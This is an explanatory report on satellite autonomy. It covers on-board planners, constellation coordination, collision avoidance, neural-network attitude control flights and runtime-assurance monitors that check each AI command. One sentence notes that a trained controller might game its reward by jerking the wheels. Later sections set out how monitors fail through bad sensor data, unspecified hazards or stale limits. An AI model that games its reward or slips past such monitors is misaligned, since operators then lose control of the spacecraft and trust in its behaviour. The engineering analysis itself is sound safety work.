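Advanced Space (2024), a Colorado company, announced in November 2024 that the Space Force was funding it to study how machine learning could guide satellites to "proper, self-preserving actions" when no human can intervene. The Phase I contract, under a US government programme for small businesses, pays for a feasibility study, not flight equipment. The company said that people still run space assets "almost completely" from the ground. Its chief technology officer said it aimed to reduce human operators' workload, not eliminate it.

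Kruchten and Todd described a more ambitious Air Force programme in the late 1980s, in which three main contractors were building software to diagnose and resolve unforeseen faults. The programme's long-term goal was to design an autonomous satellite. More than 30 years later, the Space Force was paying for another feasibility study, which suggests that it still lacked a system it trusted to do this work.

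## Planning work and coordinating many satellites in orbit

A satellite that can navigate and repair itself still stops being useful when it finishes its last list of commands, unless it can plan its own work. A group of satellites also has to divide up the work without a control centre.

### A small planning problem

An on-board planner starts with a list of goals, such as photographing a harbour before noon, each with a priority. It also has a model of how much energy and memory each activity uses and how long the satellite takes to turn between targets. It uses these to build a schedule that stays within all of the satellite's limits. A second program, the executive, carries out the schedule and compares telemetry with the planner's predictions. If they differ, or if a new goal comes in, the planner repairs the rest of the schedule, which the executive then carries out and checks in the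 same way.

The simplest part of the model keeps track of the battery. If the battery holds $E$ watt-hours now, then after a short time $\Delta t$ it will hold

$$E' = \min\big(E_{\max},\; E + (P_{\text{sun}} - P_{\text{load}})\,\Delta t\big)$$

Here $P_{\text{sun}}$ is the power from the solar panels and $P_{\text{load}}$ is the power the satellite uses. The planner rejects any schedule in which the battery would fall below a set reserve.

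Suppose a radar satellite has just entered the Earth's shadow and will stay there for 35 minutes. After setting aside the reserve and the energy for its bus, it has 50 watt-hours left to use. Once it is back in sunlight, it will store energy at a net rate of 80 watts.

| Task | Priority | Energy | When it is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar image of a harbour | 10 | 40 watt-hours | Minute 10 |
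| Radar image of an airfield | 7 | 25 watt-hours | Minute 20 |
| Send stored pictures to another satellite | 6 | 20 watt-hours | Any start up to minute 60 |

The three tasks need 85 watt-hours. A planner that considered only the 50 watt-hours in the battery would choose the airfield and the transmission, whose priorities add up to 13, over the harbour alone. A planner that also modelled the sunrise would choose the harbour and the transmission, which score 16. The harbour image would leave 10 watt-hours in the battery, and seven and a half minutes of sunlight on the panels would supply the other 10 needed for the transmission, which could start at minute 43.

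The answer could change if the satellite's memory were full, because it would have to transmit data to make room for a new image. It would then have 30 watt-hours left in the dark, enough to photograph the airfield but not the harbour. The time it takes to turn also limits what it can photograph. A low satellite travels 200 km along the ground in less than half a minute, so if it needs 40 seconds to turn, it can photograph only one of two targets that far apart.

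If the harbour image uses 46 watt-hours instead of 40, the satellite needs 12 minutes of sunlight to make up the shortfall, so the planner moves the transmission to minute 47. If a damaged panel had cut the net gain to 30 watts, recharging would take until minute 67, and the planner would have to drop the task or look for a later opportunity.

Adding up priorities can produce plans that a commander would not want. Eleven tasks with a priority of 1 add up to more than one task with a priority of 10, so the satellite might skip a missile site to take eleven routine pictures. Under a strict ranking, no number of minor tasks could displace a major one. Someone has to choose the rule and set the priorities before the outage. By the tenth week of a war, priorities from the first week may be badly out of date.

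A planner can check all eight combinations of three tasks, but 30 tasks have more than a billion combinations, even ignoring timing. Practical planners therefore look for a good schedule rather than the best one.

### EO-1

NASA's Remote Agent planned a spacecraft's activities for a few days in 1999. Earth Observing-1 (EO-1), a NASA test satellite launched in November 2000, used an on-board planner for its routine work for more than a decade. Engineers at JPL uploaded the software, the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment, after launch and tested it in 2003 and 2004.

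CASPER, the planner on EO-1, used a method called iterative repair. It started with a schedule that might contain conflicts, such as two images at the same time or more data than the memory could hold. It picked one conflict, tried to fix it by moving, removing or adding an activity, and repeated this until no conflicts remained. If something changed, CASPER could repair the existing schedule instead of building a new one, which mattered because the processor ran at about 12 MHz.

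Other programs on the satellite searched new images for volcanic eruptions, floods, cloud and melting ice. If one found something, it gave CASPER a new goal, and CASPER could replace a less important image with a second look. In May 2004 the software detected the heat of the lava lake at Mount Erebus in Antarctica and had the satellite photograph the volcano again within hours, with no request from the ground. The executive checked commands again before running them, and the satellite's ordinary fault protection remained as a last defence against a bad plan.

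Steve Chien, who led the work at JPL, and his colleagues reported that the software cut EO-1's operating costs by more than $1 million a year. Before it was installed, staff turned each image request into a detailed sequence of commands and checked the commands. Afterward, they could send the satellite the request, and the software would work out the commands.

EO-1 is strong evidence that on-board planning can work for years on a very modest computer. But its ground crew stayed in regular contact, sent new goals and maintained its orbit, so the experiment did not test how useful a planner's choices would be after months without new instructions.

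The Space Force is moving towards the same style of commanding, with the planner on the ground. Kelly Hammett, head of its Space Rapid Capabilities Office, described software called R2C2 that plans a series of manoeuvres, lets an operator compare several versions and uploads the chosen one as a complete mission. *Space Force Is Testing AI to Automate Ops*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the office had already used it for live contacts with experimental satellites. Operators should have far fewer commands to type, but a satellite that loses contact still has only the last mission they sent.

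### Milstar and the difference between payload and bus

Milstar, a US military communications system, made some decisions in orbit a decade before EO-1's planner did. It was designed to keep commanders in touch with their forces during a major war, including a nuclear one. The first satellite launched on 7 February 1994, and the Space Force retired it from mission use on 5 May 2026, as Ayre reported in *The Legacy of Milstar 1*.

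Milstar satellites processed signals on board, whereas a simple relay satellite such as Galaxy 15 relies on ground equipment to decide where each message goes. The U.S. Air Force's 2007 fact sheet *Milstar Satellite Communications System* compares each satellite to a "smart switchboard in space". When a user's terminal requested a connection, the satellite set up the circuit, maintained it, changed it if necessary and took it down afterwards. If the other user was on the far side of the world, the satellite passed the traffic by crosslink to another Milstar satellite that could reach them.

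Milstar relayed messages without routing them through the ground, but it still depended on ground crews to keep its satellites working. A Space Force historian called it an "autonomous, ironclad network in orbit", which fairly describes how it handled calls but not how the satellite bus was run. According to the fact sheet, an Air Force squadron in Colorado controlled the satellites in real time and managed their communications payloads. The Air Force used dispersed ground stations, some of them mobile, to keep that control during a war.

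When officials call a satellite autonomous, it matters whether they mean the payload or the bus, because a payload that routes calls by itself still depends on its bus. Payload autonomy is also easier to introduce, because a mistake usually means only a dropped call or a wasted picture, while operators can lose the satellite if the bus is controlled wrongly.

### Blackjack and Pit Boss

The most ambitious recent US attempt to combine the two was Blackjack, a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Its 2018 solicitation described a constellation of 60 to 200 small satellites at altitudes of 500 to 1,300 km, with one operations centre for all the government's satellites and payloads. The constellation was to be able to run for 30 days without that centre, and each payload was to work autonomously for more than 24 hours, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA asks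 industry to develop small, secure military satellites* (2018). In 1981, the Air Force had specified twice that 30-day period for full performance.

Each satellite would carry a computer called Pit Boss. DARPA's *Blackjack Autonomy and Integration Proposers Day* (2018) defined it as a distributed network that would rapidly "self-task, process, and distribute" information to users. If a soldier asked for a picture of a road, for example, the Pit Boss units would determine which satellite could take it first, process the image in orbit and send the result directly to the soldier. Pit Boss would also encrypt the payload's data and carry commands and telemetry to and from the bus, so it could plan missions around the satellite's condition.

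DARPA wanted to show that such a constellation could operate "without the need for human satellite operators", according to Airforce Technology's summary of the concept. Paul "Rusty" Thomas, the programme's first manager, was slightly less ambitious. In AFCEA's *DARPA Doubles Down on Blackjack*, he still expected to need a very small team for the whole constellation. He also said that the 20 planned demonstration satellites would become an operational system only if another agency paid for it.

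Three teams developed versions of Pit Boss. In April 2020, SEAKR Engineering announced that it would continue as the only main contractor, Defense News reported. A $60.4 million contract followed in 2021. The programme tested some of the parts separately before building the satellites. Mandrake 1, a CubeSat, tested Pit Boss processing chips in orbit. Mandrake 2 was a pair of satellites with laser crosslinks. Workers accidentally damaged both while preparing them for a January 2021 launch, and they flew that June, according to eoPortal's *Blackjack Program*.

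On 14 April 2022, the two Mandrake 2 satellites held a laser link for about 40 minutes. Shephard Media's *Raytheon subsidiary showcases inter-satellite communication* reports that they transferred more than 280 gigabytes over 11 km, which works out at roughly 0.9 gigabits a second. eoPortal gives a distance of about 100 km and a different amount of data, so the exact performance is unclear. The link was still an important success for relatively cheap equipment. General Atomics built another pair of laser-link satellites for the Space Development Agency that flew on the same launch, but they tumbled and the company never made contact with them.

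DARPA had planned to launch 20 Blackjack satellites by 2022, and the last phase of the 2018 plan called for six months of operation in two orbital planes. In 2021 Stephen Forbes, who had taken over as manager, expected to fly two kinds of payload, a radio-frequency package and a missile-warning sensor, according to Breaking Defense's *DARPA 'Likely' To Demo Only 2 Blackjack Payloads* (2021). DARPA launched only four satellites, on 12 June 2023. They were identical, each with a Pit Boss unit, a radio-frequency payload and four laser terminals. Forbes told SpaceNews that DARPA planned to launch no more.

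Supply problems had delayed Blackjack's launch, but the larger reason for the cut was that the Space Development Agency had already started building a low-orbit constellation for the Pentagon. Blackjack was meant to prove that the military could use cheap commercial satellites in large numbers, and by 2023 few people still doubted it. Autonomy was as relevant a goal as before, but the cut also removed the constellation that would have tested it.

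In January 2024, the company that built the buses announced that the four satellites had completed "critical milestones" (SatNews, *RTX completes DARPA Blackjack milestones with four Blue Canyon Technologies smallsats*, 2024). The company praised the quick commissioning of several spacecraft but gave no results for autonomous operation. Public accounts do not show that the satellites ever ran for 30 days without an operations centre, or that Pit Boss planned their work for any shorter period. In 2021, DARPA had ordered a prototype ground operations centre for the constellation for $10.8 million.

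Blackjack therefore provides some evidence for laser links and military use of commercial buses, but almost none that satellites can operate unattended for months. Even a complete success with four satellites would not have shown how Pit Boss would coordinate 60 or 200.

### Agreeing on a plan when links drop

Satellites in a group need plans that don't clash. One satellite could act as leader and assign the work, but the others would need a way to replace it if it failed or lost its links. Alternatively, every satellite can run the same planner on the same information. Each sends the others its position, battery level and recent observations, then calculates a plan for the whole group and carries out its own part. As long as they all have identical information, they will produce identical plans and do not need to negotiate.

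Lost messages break this arrangement. When four satellites each send a report to the other three, they send 12 messages in all. If each message has a 95 percent chance of arriving, the chance that all 12 arrive is

$$0.95^{12} \approx 0.54$$

so the satellites would be working from different information almost half the time. Sending every report three times raises the figure to 99.8 percent if the losses are independent. It does not help if a radio is off for an hour, which is a more likely problem in practice.

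A longer break in communication can split a group of four satellites, for example, into two pairs that cannot reach each other. Each pair may conclude that the other has failed and take over all of the work. This does little harm in photography, where the worst result is two pictures of the same place. But if a fifth satellite has failed and left a gap in the constellation, both pairs might send a satellite to fill it.

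Designers of computer networks often deal with this by requiring a majority. At least three of the four satellites would have to agree before any of them made a move that used a lot of fuel or was hard to reverse. Neither pair could reach that number alone, which would prevent conflicting moves but also leave the gap unfilled until the link came back. A sensible compromise would be to let satellites duplicate harmless tasks and require a majority for the rest.

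NASA has tested shared planning on its four Starling satellites. Its Distributed Spacecraft Autonomy software gives the group a list of tasks and combines each satellite's possible observations and priorities into one plan. In the main experiment, the satellites measured the density of electrons in the upper atmosphere from how the electrons altered GPS signals. They autonomously selected which signals to follow and divided the work. If one satellite could not do its part, the other three could adjust and finish the job, according to NASA.

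The experiment met its success criteria in March 2024. NASA describes it as the first fully distributed autonomous operation of several spacecraft, and the first time spacecraft had planned together on board without a central planner. A later version of the software could control some of the hardware. When one satellite detected a sharp rise in electron density, it turned on its crosslink radio and alerted the others, and the group worked out a joint observation plan, NASA reported. The satellites also shared large files by splitting them into pieces and exchanging the pieces, much as internet file-sharing programs do. This would be useful for an isolated constellation, since one satellite that reached a ground station could collect a software update for all the others.

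These results go well beyond anything published from Blackjack, but NASA's accounts give no figures for how often the satellites' plans disagreed or how the group performed while links were down. Starling's crosslinks did cause trouble in the navigation tests. Starling also had only four satellites. To study larger groups, NASA's team ran nearly 100 tests over two years on flight computers on the ground, simulating a navigation constellation around the Moon. The team planned a second round with bigger swarms from 2026.

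### Avoiding collisions

SpaceX has by far the most experience with satellites that steer themselves, through its Starlink internet constellation. The company uploads predicted orbits for other objects, and software on each satellite estimates the chance of a collision and plans a small burn if the risk is too high. The earlier the burn, the smaller it can be. Changing a satellite's speed by 1 cm per second 12 hours before a possible collision moves it about 1.3 km along its orbit by that time.

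SpaceX reports to the US communications regulator, the FCC, every six months on how often its satellites manoeuvre to avoid collisions. It counted 25,299 manoeuvres between December 2022 and May 2023, and 144,404, or nearly 800 a day, between December 2024 and May 2025. The constellation had grown in the meantime, but SpaceX had also lowered the collision risk at which it moves a satellite, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million or less.

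With roughly 7,000 satellites in orbit in early 2025, each one made about 20 avoidance burns in six months. A satellite in a similar orbit would miss roughly that many if it could not avoid collisions during an outage of the same length. If each close approach carried a 1 in 100,000 risk of collision, the satellite would have a 0.02 percent chance of a collision over the six months, which is much smaller than the risk from an ordinary fault. Across 7,000 satellites, the same risk would mean 1.4 expected collisions, each of which could scatter debris through the orbits the others use. A small military constellation could probably skip most avoidance burns for a few months at an acceptable risk, but a very large one could not.

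Starlink's software relies on tracking data from the ground, so it does not solve the problem of a long outage. Once those data were out of date, a satellite might dodge objects that were no longer there. On Starling, NASA combined camera tracking of nearby objects with on-board navigation software called autoNGC, which can plan burns to avoid them. A satellite with this equipment would need less from the ground, although small debris is generally too faint for a star tracker to see.

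When two satellites that can steer themselves approach each other, their independent decisions can cancel out. Suppose they are due to pass 100 metres apart, and the software on each raises its satellite's path by 500 metres. They will still pass 100 metres apart. Either manoeuvre would have worked if the other satellite had stayed on course.

When two satellites might collide, the simplest solution is for their operators to agree in advance which one moves. Under an agreement from March 2021, Starlink satellites move out of the way of NASA's spacecraft, and NASA leaves its own on course. Before that, operators relied on messages between people. In September 2019, the European Space Agency moved its Aeolus satellite to avoid a Starlink satellite after SpaceX's staff missed an update about the rising risk, which the company blamed on a fault in its paging system. NASA and SpaceX have since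 tested automatic coordination between NASA's Starling satellites and Starlink, with the operators' systems exchanging planned paths through a service on the ground.

A military satellite without ground contact could not use such a service, and its owner might not want to publish its planned path anyway. The satellite would probably be safest following the last path its owner shared and leaving the other satellite to move. But in a war, a predictable path also helps an enemy aim at it.

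### The Space Development Agency's constellation

The Space Development Agency (SDA), the Pentagon organisation whose plans overtook Blackjack, is building a network of at least 300 to 500 low-orbit satellites to track missiles and carry data. It buys them in batches called tranches, and each satellite should last about five years. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Derek Tournear, then the agency's director, said in late 2024 that autonomous operations would be a key feature of Tranche 4, which was due to start launching in 2030. He did not say how long the satellites would have to run unattended, and the agency has not published a figure comparable to Blackjack's 30 days.

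The earlier tranches aim for constant contact instead. In Tranche 1, which began launching in September 2025, seven tracking satellites in each orbital plane should form a complete ring and pass data by laser to whichever satellite can reach the ground. According to GAO's January audit, *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026), ground systems would still monitor the satellites' health and plan their manoeuvres. Each contractor supplies a system for its own satellites, and these systems connect to a shared one at two operations centres.

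The missile-tracking payload also depends on the ground. A computer on each satellite finds the missile in its infrared images and works out a two-dimensional track, which shows the missile's direction but not its distance. The two operations centres then combine tracks from several satellites into a three-dimensional one. Having hundreds of satellites protects the network well against losing a few of them, but much less against losing both centres. Without the centres, the satellites could still detect a launch, but under the present design nothing in orbit would turn their separate tracks into a position.

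In February 2023, SDA hired Raytheon to build seven more tracking satellites for Tranche 1, mainly to improve coverage of the Indo-Pacific. By the end of the year, Raytheon had asked to end the contract. Its representatives told GAO that they had underestimated how complex the system would be, including what a satellite must do when it loses its network connection and has to operate without ground control. They did not think they could finish the extra software before launch. In early 2024, SDA and Raytheon agreed to drop the satellites and reduce the contract to two studies.

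Raytheon had also overlooked the work of sending data to the ground almost instantly and with very few interruptions, so autonomy was not the only difficulty. Even so, the case supports Pivirotto's 1981 warning that software would cause more trouble than hardware. It also shows that autonomy can suffer under a tight schedule, since SDA wants a new tranche every two years and a contractor can easily underestimate the software for rare emergencies in its bid.

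Other findings suggest that the earlier work Tranche 4 builds on is not yet reliable. One tracking contractor started Tranche 1 with flight software at level 4 on the nine-level scale of technical readiness, meaning engineers had tested it only in a laboratory. The contractor missed its target of level 6 by the final design review. In the demonstration batch, Tranche 0, a sensor supplier launched satellites without the software to process their images on board. The first satellite received it in March 2025, after nearly two years in orbit.

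Progress on the laser links has also been slow. GAO found in an earlier audit that, by December 2024, one of the four Tranche 0 contractors had demonstrated three of the eight planned laser capabilities and another had demonstrated one. By July 2025, only SpaceX and York Space Systems had connected satellites from different contractors in orbit, and both used terminals from the same supplier. If the links are unreliable, the satellites will lose contact with the ground more often and have more trouble coordinating with each other, so they will need more autonomy but have less information to share.

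GAO describes Tranche 4 as the replacement for Tranche 1, so SDA could add autonomy to satellites it has to buy anyway. Because its satellites have short lives, SDA avoids one of the obstacles that held back the 1980s programme, when an Air Force manager who left autonomy out of a design might not get another chance to add it for a decade.

### Chinese experiments

China's best-known test of on-board decision-making took place on Qimingxing-1, a small imaging satellite launched in 2022. A team led by Wang Mi at Wuhan University let an artificial-intelligence program control the satellite's observations for 24 hours, the South China Morning Post reported in April 2023, citing the team's paper in a Chinese journal. Without human instructions, the program chose places on the ground and directed the satellite to observe them more closely. They included Patna, an Indian city where an army regiment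 is based, and the Japanese port of Osaka, which US Navy ships sometimes visit.

Like EO-1, Qimingxing-1 could choose a target without a request from the ground, but the targets it chose were places of possible military interest. The test lasted one day and covered only where to point a camera, so it does not show whether a satellite can maintain its bus, save energy for more important work or make sensible choices for months. It also took place almost 20 years after EO-1 began planning its own observations, so it is not evidence of a Chinese lead.

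China has invested more visibly in computing power. In May 2025 the company ADA Space and the research institute Zhejiang Lab launched the first 12 satellites of a planned constellation that processes data in orbit and shares it by laser. The hardware could support shared planning like Starling's, but its announced purpose is to analyse data, not to control the satellites. BeiDou is still the strongest evidence of Chinese satellites working together, because it uses crosslinks in its everyday service.

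## Neural-network control and the problem of verification

The programs on EO-1 and Qimingxing-1 chose what to photograph, while conventional software turned the satellites. In July 2026 the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) announced that a neural network had controlled how a CubeSat turned. AFRL uploaded the network after the satellite was in orbit. According to AFRL (2026), the network steered the satellite to its objective and avoided hazardous conditions within a single orbit and without human intervention. Attitude control is a function of the bus, so a serious enough mistake could result in the loss of the whole satellite.

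The satellite also carried two safety systems. A "watchdog" detects when the network is approaching situations that engineers have not verified, so that a backup can take over. "Guardrails" compare the satellite's state and the network's outputs with preset limits and intervene when a limit is near. On this flight both ran in shadow mode, where they processed live data and recorded how they would have responded but could not act.

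The flight showed that a learned controller can point a real satellite for part of an orbit, whereas a six-month outage in low orbit lasts about 2,700 orbits. The network did not manage power, plan engine burns or repair faults. AFRL's announcement did not include pointing errors or how often the safety systems would have stepped in. Shadow-mode records may show when a guardrail would have acted, but they cannot show whether the backup would have brought the satellite to safety.

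*A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) describes what may be the same flight. On a CubeSat about the size of a large shoebox, a network generated waypoints, or intermediate pointing directions, that kept a fixed sensor on its target and the Sun outside the sensor's exclusion zone. After the flight, the team reran its ground tests from the satellite's actual starting state, and the results closely matched the flight. The paper concludes that ground tests can accurately predict behaviour in orbit. The match is good evidence that the team modelled the satellite's motion well, but it comes from one kind of task, and the team could not make the comparison until it knew the starting state.

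### How a network learns to point a satellite

Reinforcement learning trains a network by trial and error in a simulation. AFRL has said little about its own training, but a German team published nearly all the details of a similar experiment. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team trained a network for InnoCube, a 4.2 kg satellite launched in January 2025.

Once a second, the network receives 39 numbers, including the satellite's attitude error, turn rates and reaction wheel speeds, both current and from one second earlier. It outputs three torques, one for each wheel. The simulator then works out how the satellite moves and calculates a reward. The training program adjusts the network to make actions that led to higher rewards more likely. The last stage of training alone took a billion steps, or about 32 years of simulated flight.

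The network receives the highest reward when the satellite is within about 1° of its target, a smaller reward for moving closer, and a penalty for moving away or turning too fast. The team also penalised abrupt changes of command, because the network might otherwise have learned to collect rewards by jerking the wheels back and forth. Training maximises the reward that engineers wrote down, which may differ from what they wanted.

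A simulator never matches the real satellite exactly, so the team varied the simulated physics during training, for example by changing the satellite's resistance to turning by up to 15 percent on each axis. A network that works across the whole range is more likely to work on the real satellite.

The finished network is a file of about 105 kilobytes. InnoCube's conventional controller calculates each torque from the pointing error and the turn rate, using a formula that an engineer can analyse to see whether the satellite will settle or start to oscillate. The numbers in the network have no individual meaning that an engineer could interpret in this way. AFRL (2024) gave "uncertainties, opaqueness, brittleness and inflexibility" as the reasons operators distrust this kind of autonomy. Brittleness is the worst of these for a long outage, because a network that performs well in familiar conditions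 can fail suddenly in unfamiliar ones.

### Other learned controllers in orbit

InnoCube's network first controlled the satellite on 30 October 2025, about nine months before AFRL's announcement. It brought the pointing error below 1° on every axis in 114 seconds and kept it there for more than four and a half minutes. In December it made seven identical turns in one 15-minute session and six different ones in another. The largest error after settling was 0.91°.

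InnoCube's conventional controller reached the same 1° standard in only three of the seven identical turns and two of the six different ones. This does not show that networks control satellites better, because engineers had tuned the conventional controller by hand for a satellite whose strictest task needed pointing within 17°, and had not adjusted it after launch.

The errors also leave out any mistake in the satellite's estimate of its attitude. InnoCube has no star tracker, so the team measured attitude only by adding up gyroscope readings. A gyroscope that misreads the turn rate by 0.02° per second, about what the team allowed for on one axis in training, would accumulate an 18° error in 15 minutes. The network followed the satellite's estimate to within a degree, but the true pointing error could have been much larger.

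The network handled faults that were missing from the simulation. After power-on, a wheel could fail to respond to commands for up to 20 seconds, and in one test a speed reading jumped by 185 revolutions per minute. The seven identical turns took 44 to 96 seconds to settle in orbit, compared with 14 to 38 seconds in simulation.

The US Naval Research Laboratory had already tested a learned controller in weightlessness. On 27 May 2025 a neural network flew Astrobee, a 30 cm cube-shaped robot that uses electric fans to move around inside the International Space Station. *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY) International Space Station Astrobee Testing* (Chapin, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) reports eight manoeuvres in about seven minutes. The network was less accurate than the robot's normal controller, but the manoeuvres it completed met the robot's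 success standard, which allows errors of up to 10 cm and 20°.

The robot's first attempt to dock failed. Its position error exceeded a preset threshold, and the software switched from the neural network to the normal controller, which held the robot still. A human operator then started a second attempt, which succeeded. Chapin and colleagues suspected that the robot's position estimate was wrong but could not establish the cause. This is the most useful safety result from the recent flights, because the backup controller took over from the network when the docking went wrong.

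The failure was not surprising. *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment* (2025) reports that the same network reached its goal in 92 percent of simulated trials. If each of the eight manoeuvres had that chance of success, the chance of at least one failure was almost 50 percent.

In August 2026 the US defence company Shield AI announced a longer test of a higher-level task (Shield AI, 2026). Its Hivemind software balanced imaging, battery charge and pointing for a group of six satellites, five of them virtual. Over 24 hours the one real satellite carried out 189 commands from Hivemind, or about one every eight minutes. A separate program from the company Sedaro used a model of the satellite to predict each command's effects, and approved all 189 before they ran.

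| Flight | What the AI software controlled | Longest test | Accuracy | Safety system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astrobee, May 2025 | Force and torque | About 7 minutes in total | Within 10 cm and 20° when successful | Took over once |
| InnoCube, October to December 2025 | Reaction wheels | 15 minutes | Under 1°, measured by its own gyroscopes | Ready to act, never triggered |
| AFRL CubeSat, announced July 2026 | Orientation | Less than one orbit | Not announced | Shadow mode only |
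| Shield AI, announced August 2026 | Tasks for the satellite | 24 hours | Does not apply | Checked every command |

Networks can also supply the measurements that a controller needs. In *Learning in Orbit*, Rowen and Chung (2026) used one to find the Moon in a live thermal image so that a CubeSat could turn to follow it. They trained the network aboard the satellite and ran 12 experiments over about a year. Training in orbit could help an isolated satellite adapt as its equipment ages, but engineers' tests before launch would not cover the changed network.

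### Checking every command

Engineers cannot examine everything a neural network might do, but a simple monitor can check each command before the satellite carries it out. This method, called runtime assurance, pairs the monitor with a backup controller that engineers already trust. Kerianne Hobbs of AFRL led an introduction to the method published in an engineering magazine in 2023, according to Air Force Materiel Command. Runtime assurance is also a main focus of AFRL's three-year STARS programme, which *The Safe Trusted Autonomy* (2025) describes as research on learned control for satellite servicing. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) reports earlier work that used drones in place of spacecraft.

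The first job is to define which states are safe. Engineers write a function $h(x)$ of the satellite's state $x$ that is zero or more when the satellite is safe and negative when it is not. Suppose a sensor must never point within 30° of the Sun. Let $\theta$ be the angle between the sensor and the Sun, and $\omega$ the speed at which that angle is shrinking. A turning satellite cannot stop immediately, so the function has to include its stopping distance. If the wheels can slow the turn at a rate $\alpha$, then

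$$h(x) = \theta - 30^\circ - \frac{\omega^2}{2\alpha}$$

With $\omega$ = 1° per second and $\alpha$ = 0.05° per second squared, the satellite needs 10° to stop. At that speed, $h$ reaches zero when the sensor is 40° from the Sun.

The monitor also limits how fast $h$ may fall:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\gamma\,h(x)$$

The constant $\gamma$ sets how fast the satellite may approach the limit at a given $h$. The allowed speed falls as $h$ shrinks, and at $h = 0$ the satellite may not get any closer. If the condition always holds, $h$ can never become negative.

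Now suppose the sensor has to move to a target on the far side of the Sun, and the network commands the shortest turn, straight across it. With $\gamma$ = 0.1 per second, one turn would go like this:

1. The sensor is 70° from the Sun and closing at 1° per second, so $h$ is 30°. The condition allows $h$ to fall by 3° per second. It is falling by 1°, so the monitor lets the command through.
2. Twenty seconds later the angle is 50° and $h$ is 10°. The condition now allows a fall of exactly 1° per second.
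3. The network's next command would continue the turn and break the condition. The monitor blocks it and switches to the backup controller.
4. The backup brakes as hard as the wheels allow. The satellite stops after another 20 seconds, with the sensor 40° from the Sun.
5. The backup turns the sensor away and follows a longer path around the Sun. The monitor returns control to the network once $h$ is well above the limit, so that the two controllers don't keep switching back and forth.

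With $\gamma$ = 1 per second, the monitor would wait until the sensor was 41° from the Sun, and the satellite would stop at 31°. That gives the network more freedom but leaves only 1° for errors. Some designs adjust the network's command just enough to meet the condition instead of switching controllers. The satellite then slows more smoothly, but its computer has to find the smallest safe adjustment every second, and engineers have to verify that calculation too.

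Runtime assurance is attractive because safety depends on the monitor, the backup and the switch between them. In this example the monitor needs only a few lines of arithmetic, so engineers can check it far more thoroughly than they can check the network.

A learned controller does not have to trigger its monitor often. *Toward Trusted Onboard Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Whitney and Melville, 2025) reports a simulation by Bajenaru and colleagues in which a learned planner never triggered its runtime assurance monitor, while a rule-based planner triggered it 6.85 percent of the time. The learned planner also photographed slightly more targets.

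### When the monitor is not enough

A monitor is reliable only if its measurements are accurate. With the 18° gyroscope error described above, a sensor that the monitor calculates to be 40° from the Sun could actually be 22° from it. A separate Sun sensor would help, particularly if the network did not use it, because one faulty reading could not then cause errors in both the network and the monitor.

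A damaged wheel can also reduce the satellite's ability to brake. If the damage halves $\alpha$, the satellite needs 20° to stop. A monitor that still used the old value and intervened at 50° would stop the satellite exactly at the 30° limit. With $\gamma$ = 1, the monitor would intervene at 41° and the sensor would end up 21° from the Sun, inside the forbidden zone. The fault protection therefore has to update the monitor after each failure.

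Some satellites have no simple safe state. InnoCube had one, since its safety system would have stopped all commands and let the satellite tumble. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026) points out that this was acceptable only because InnoCube's solar panels collect enough power in any orientation. A tumbling satellite with panels on only one side might run down its battery. A robot holding another spacecraft would have to keep its grip or back away carefully.

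After a shutdown, InnoCube would also have waited for an operator to reset it. In a six-month outage, the backup has to continue the mission. If a network reached a limit on the third day and the satellite never switched back, the backup would have to run the satellite for the other 177 days. A backup that can do this could run it for the whole outage, so the network would improve performance but would not be needed for endurance. The strongest reason to use a network would be to handle damage that a conventional controller cannot, but none of these flights tested that.

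A monitor also doesn't protect against hazards that nobody specified. Mars Global Surveyor's safety response, for instance, had no check for heat. Adding more limits can create conflicts. If a satellite's solar panels and a delicate sensor face the same way, turning that side towards the Sun to charge a low battery would break the sensor's limit. Somebody has to decide in advance which limit takes priority.

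A satellite can also stay safe but fail to do its task. If the network keeps commanding the same path across the Sun and the monitor keeps blocking it, the satellite never reaches its target. A ground crew would notice within a few contacts, but an isolated satellite would need a timer that detects the lack of progress and either gives the task to the backup or drops it.

### The error that ground tests missed

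In 1981 the Air Force already required autonomy that engineers could test. The Remote Agent experiment shows how hard this is even without a neural network. On 17 May 1999 the software took control of Deep Space 1, a NASA test probe. The next day, controllers noticed that it had not turned off the probe's engine as planned.

Part of the software had stopped because of a deadlock, a state in which a program waits for something that will never happen. Remote Agent ran several processes at once. One checked whether an event had occurred, found that it had not, and prepared to wait for a signal. Another process sent the signal after the check but before the wait began, so the first process missed it and kept waiting.

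Ground tests had not revealed the error because it occurred only with exact timing. Suppose an event falls into the gap once in 100,000 checks. A test with 1,000 checks would have a 1 percent chance of revealing the error. A satellite making 1,000 checks a day for 180 days would have an 83 percent chance of encountering it.

Early in Remote Agent's development, NASA researchers examined one part of the software with a model checker, a program that goes through every possible order of events in a simplified model. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues (2000), in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, reported that the model checker found five timing errors. The developers acknowledged that testing would not have found them. The error that stopped Remote Agent in flight had the same form as one of the five, but was in a related part of the software that the researchers had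 not checked.

The ground team regained control and ran a shorter test on 21 May, in which the software met its remaining goals. A satellite without a ground team would need an independent timer to restart software that had stopped responding. After restarting, the software would also have to determine what it had been doing, including whether the engine was still on.

### How many missions would prove it

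Flight tests alone would take a very long time to show that a satellite can reliably run for six months. Suppose each six-month mission has the same chance $p$ of failure, and that failures are independent. The chance that $n$ missions all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. To show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below $p$, a force needs enough successes in a row that this chance is no more than 5 percent:

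$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

Showing with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 percent would take 299 six-month missions without a failure, or about 150 years of satellite time. A force with 50 identical satellites would need three years of continuous trials.

| Failure rate to rule out | Six-month missions needed, with no failures | Satellite-years |
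|---|---|---|
| 50 percent or more | 5 | 2.5 |
| 20 percent or more | 14 | 7 |
| 10 percent or more | 29 | 14.5 |
| 5 percent or more | 59 | 29.5 |
| 1 percent or more | 299 | 149.5 |

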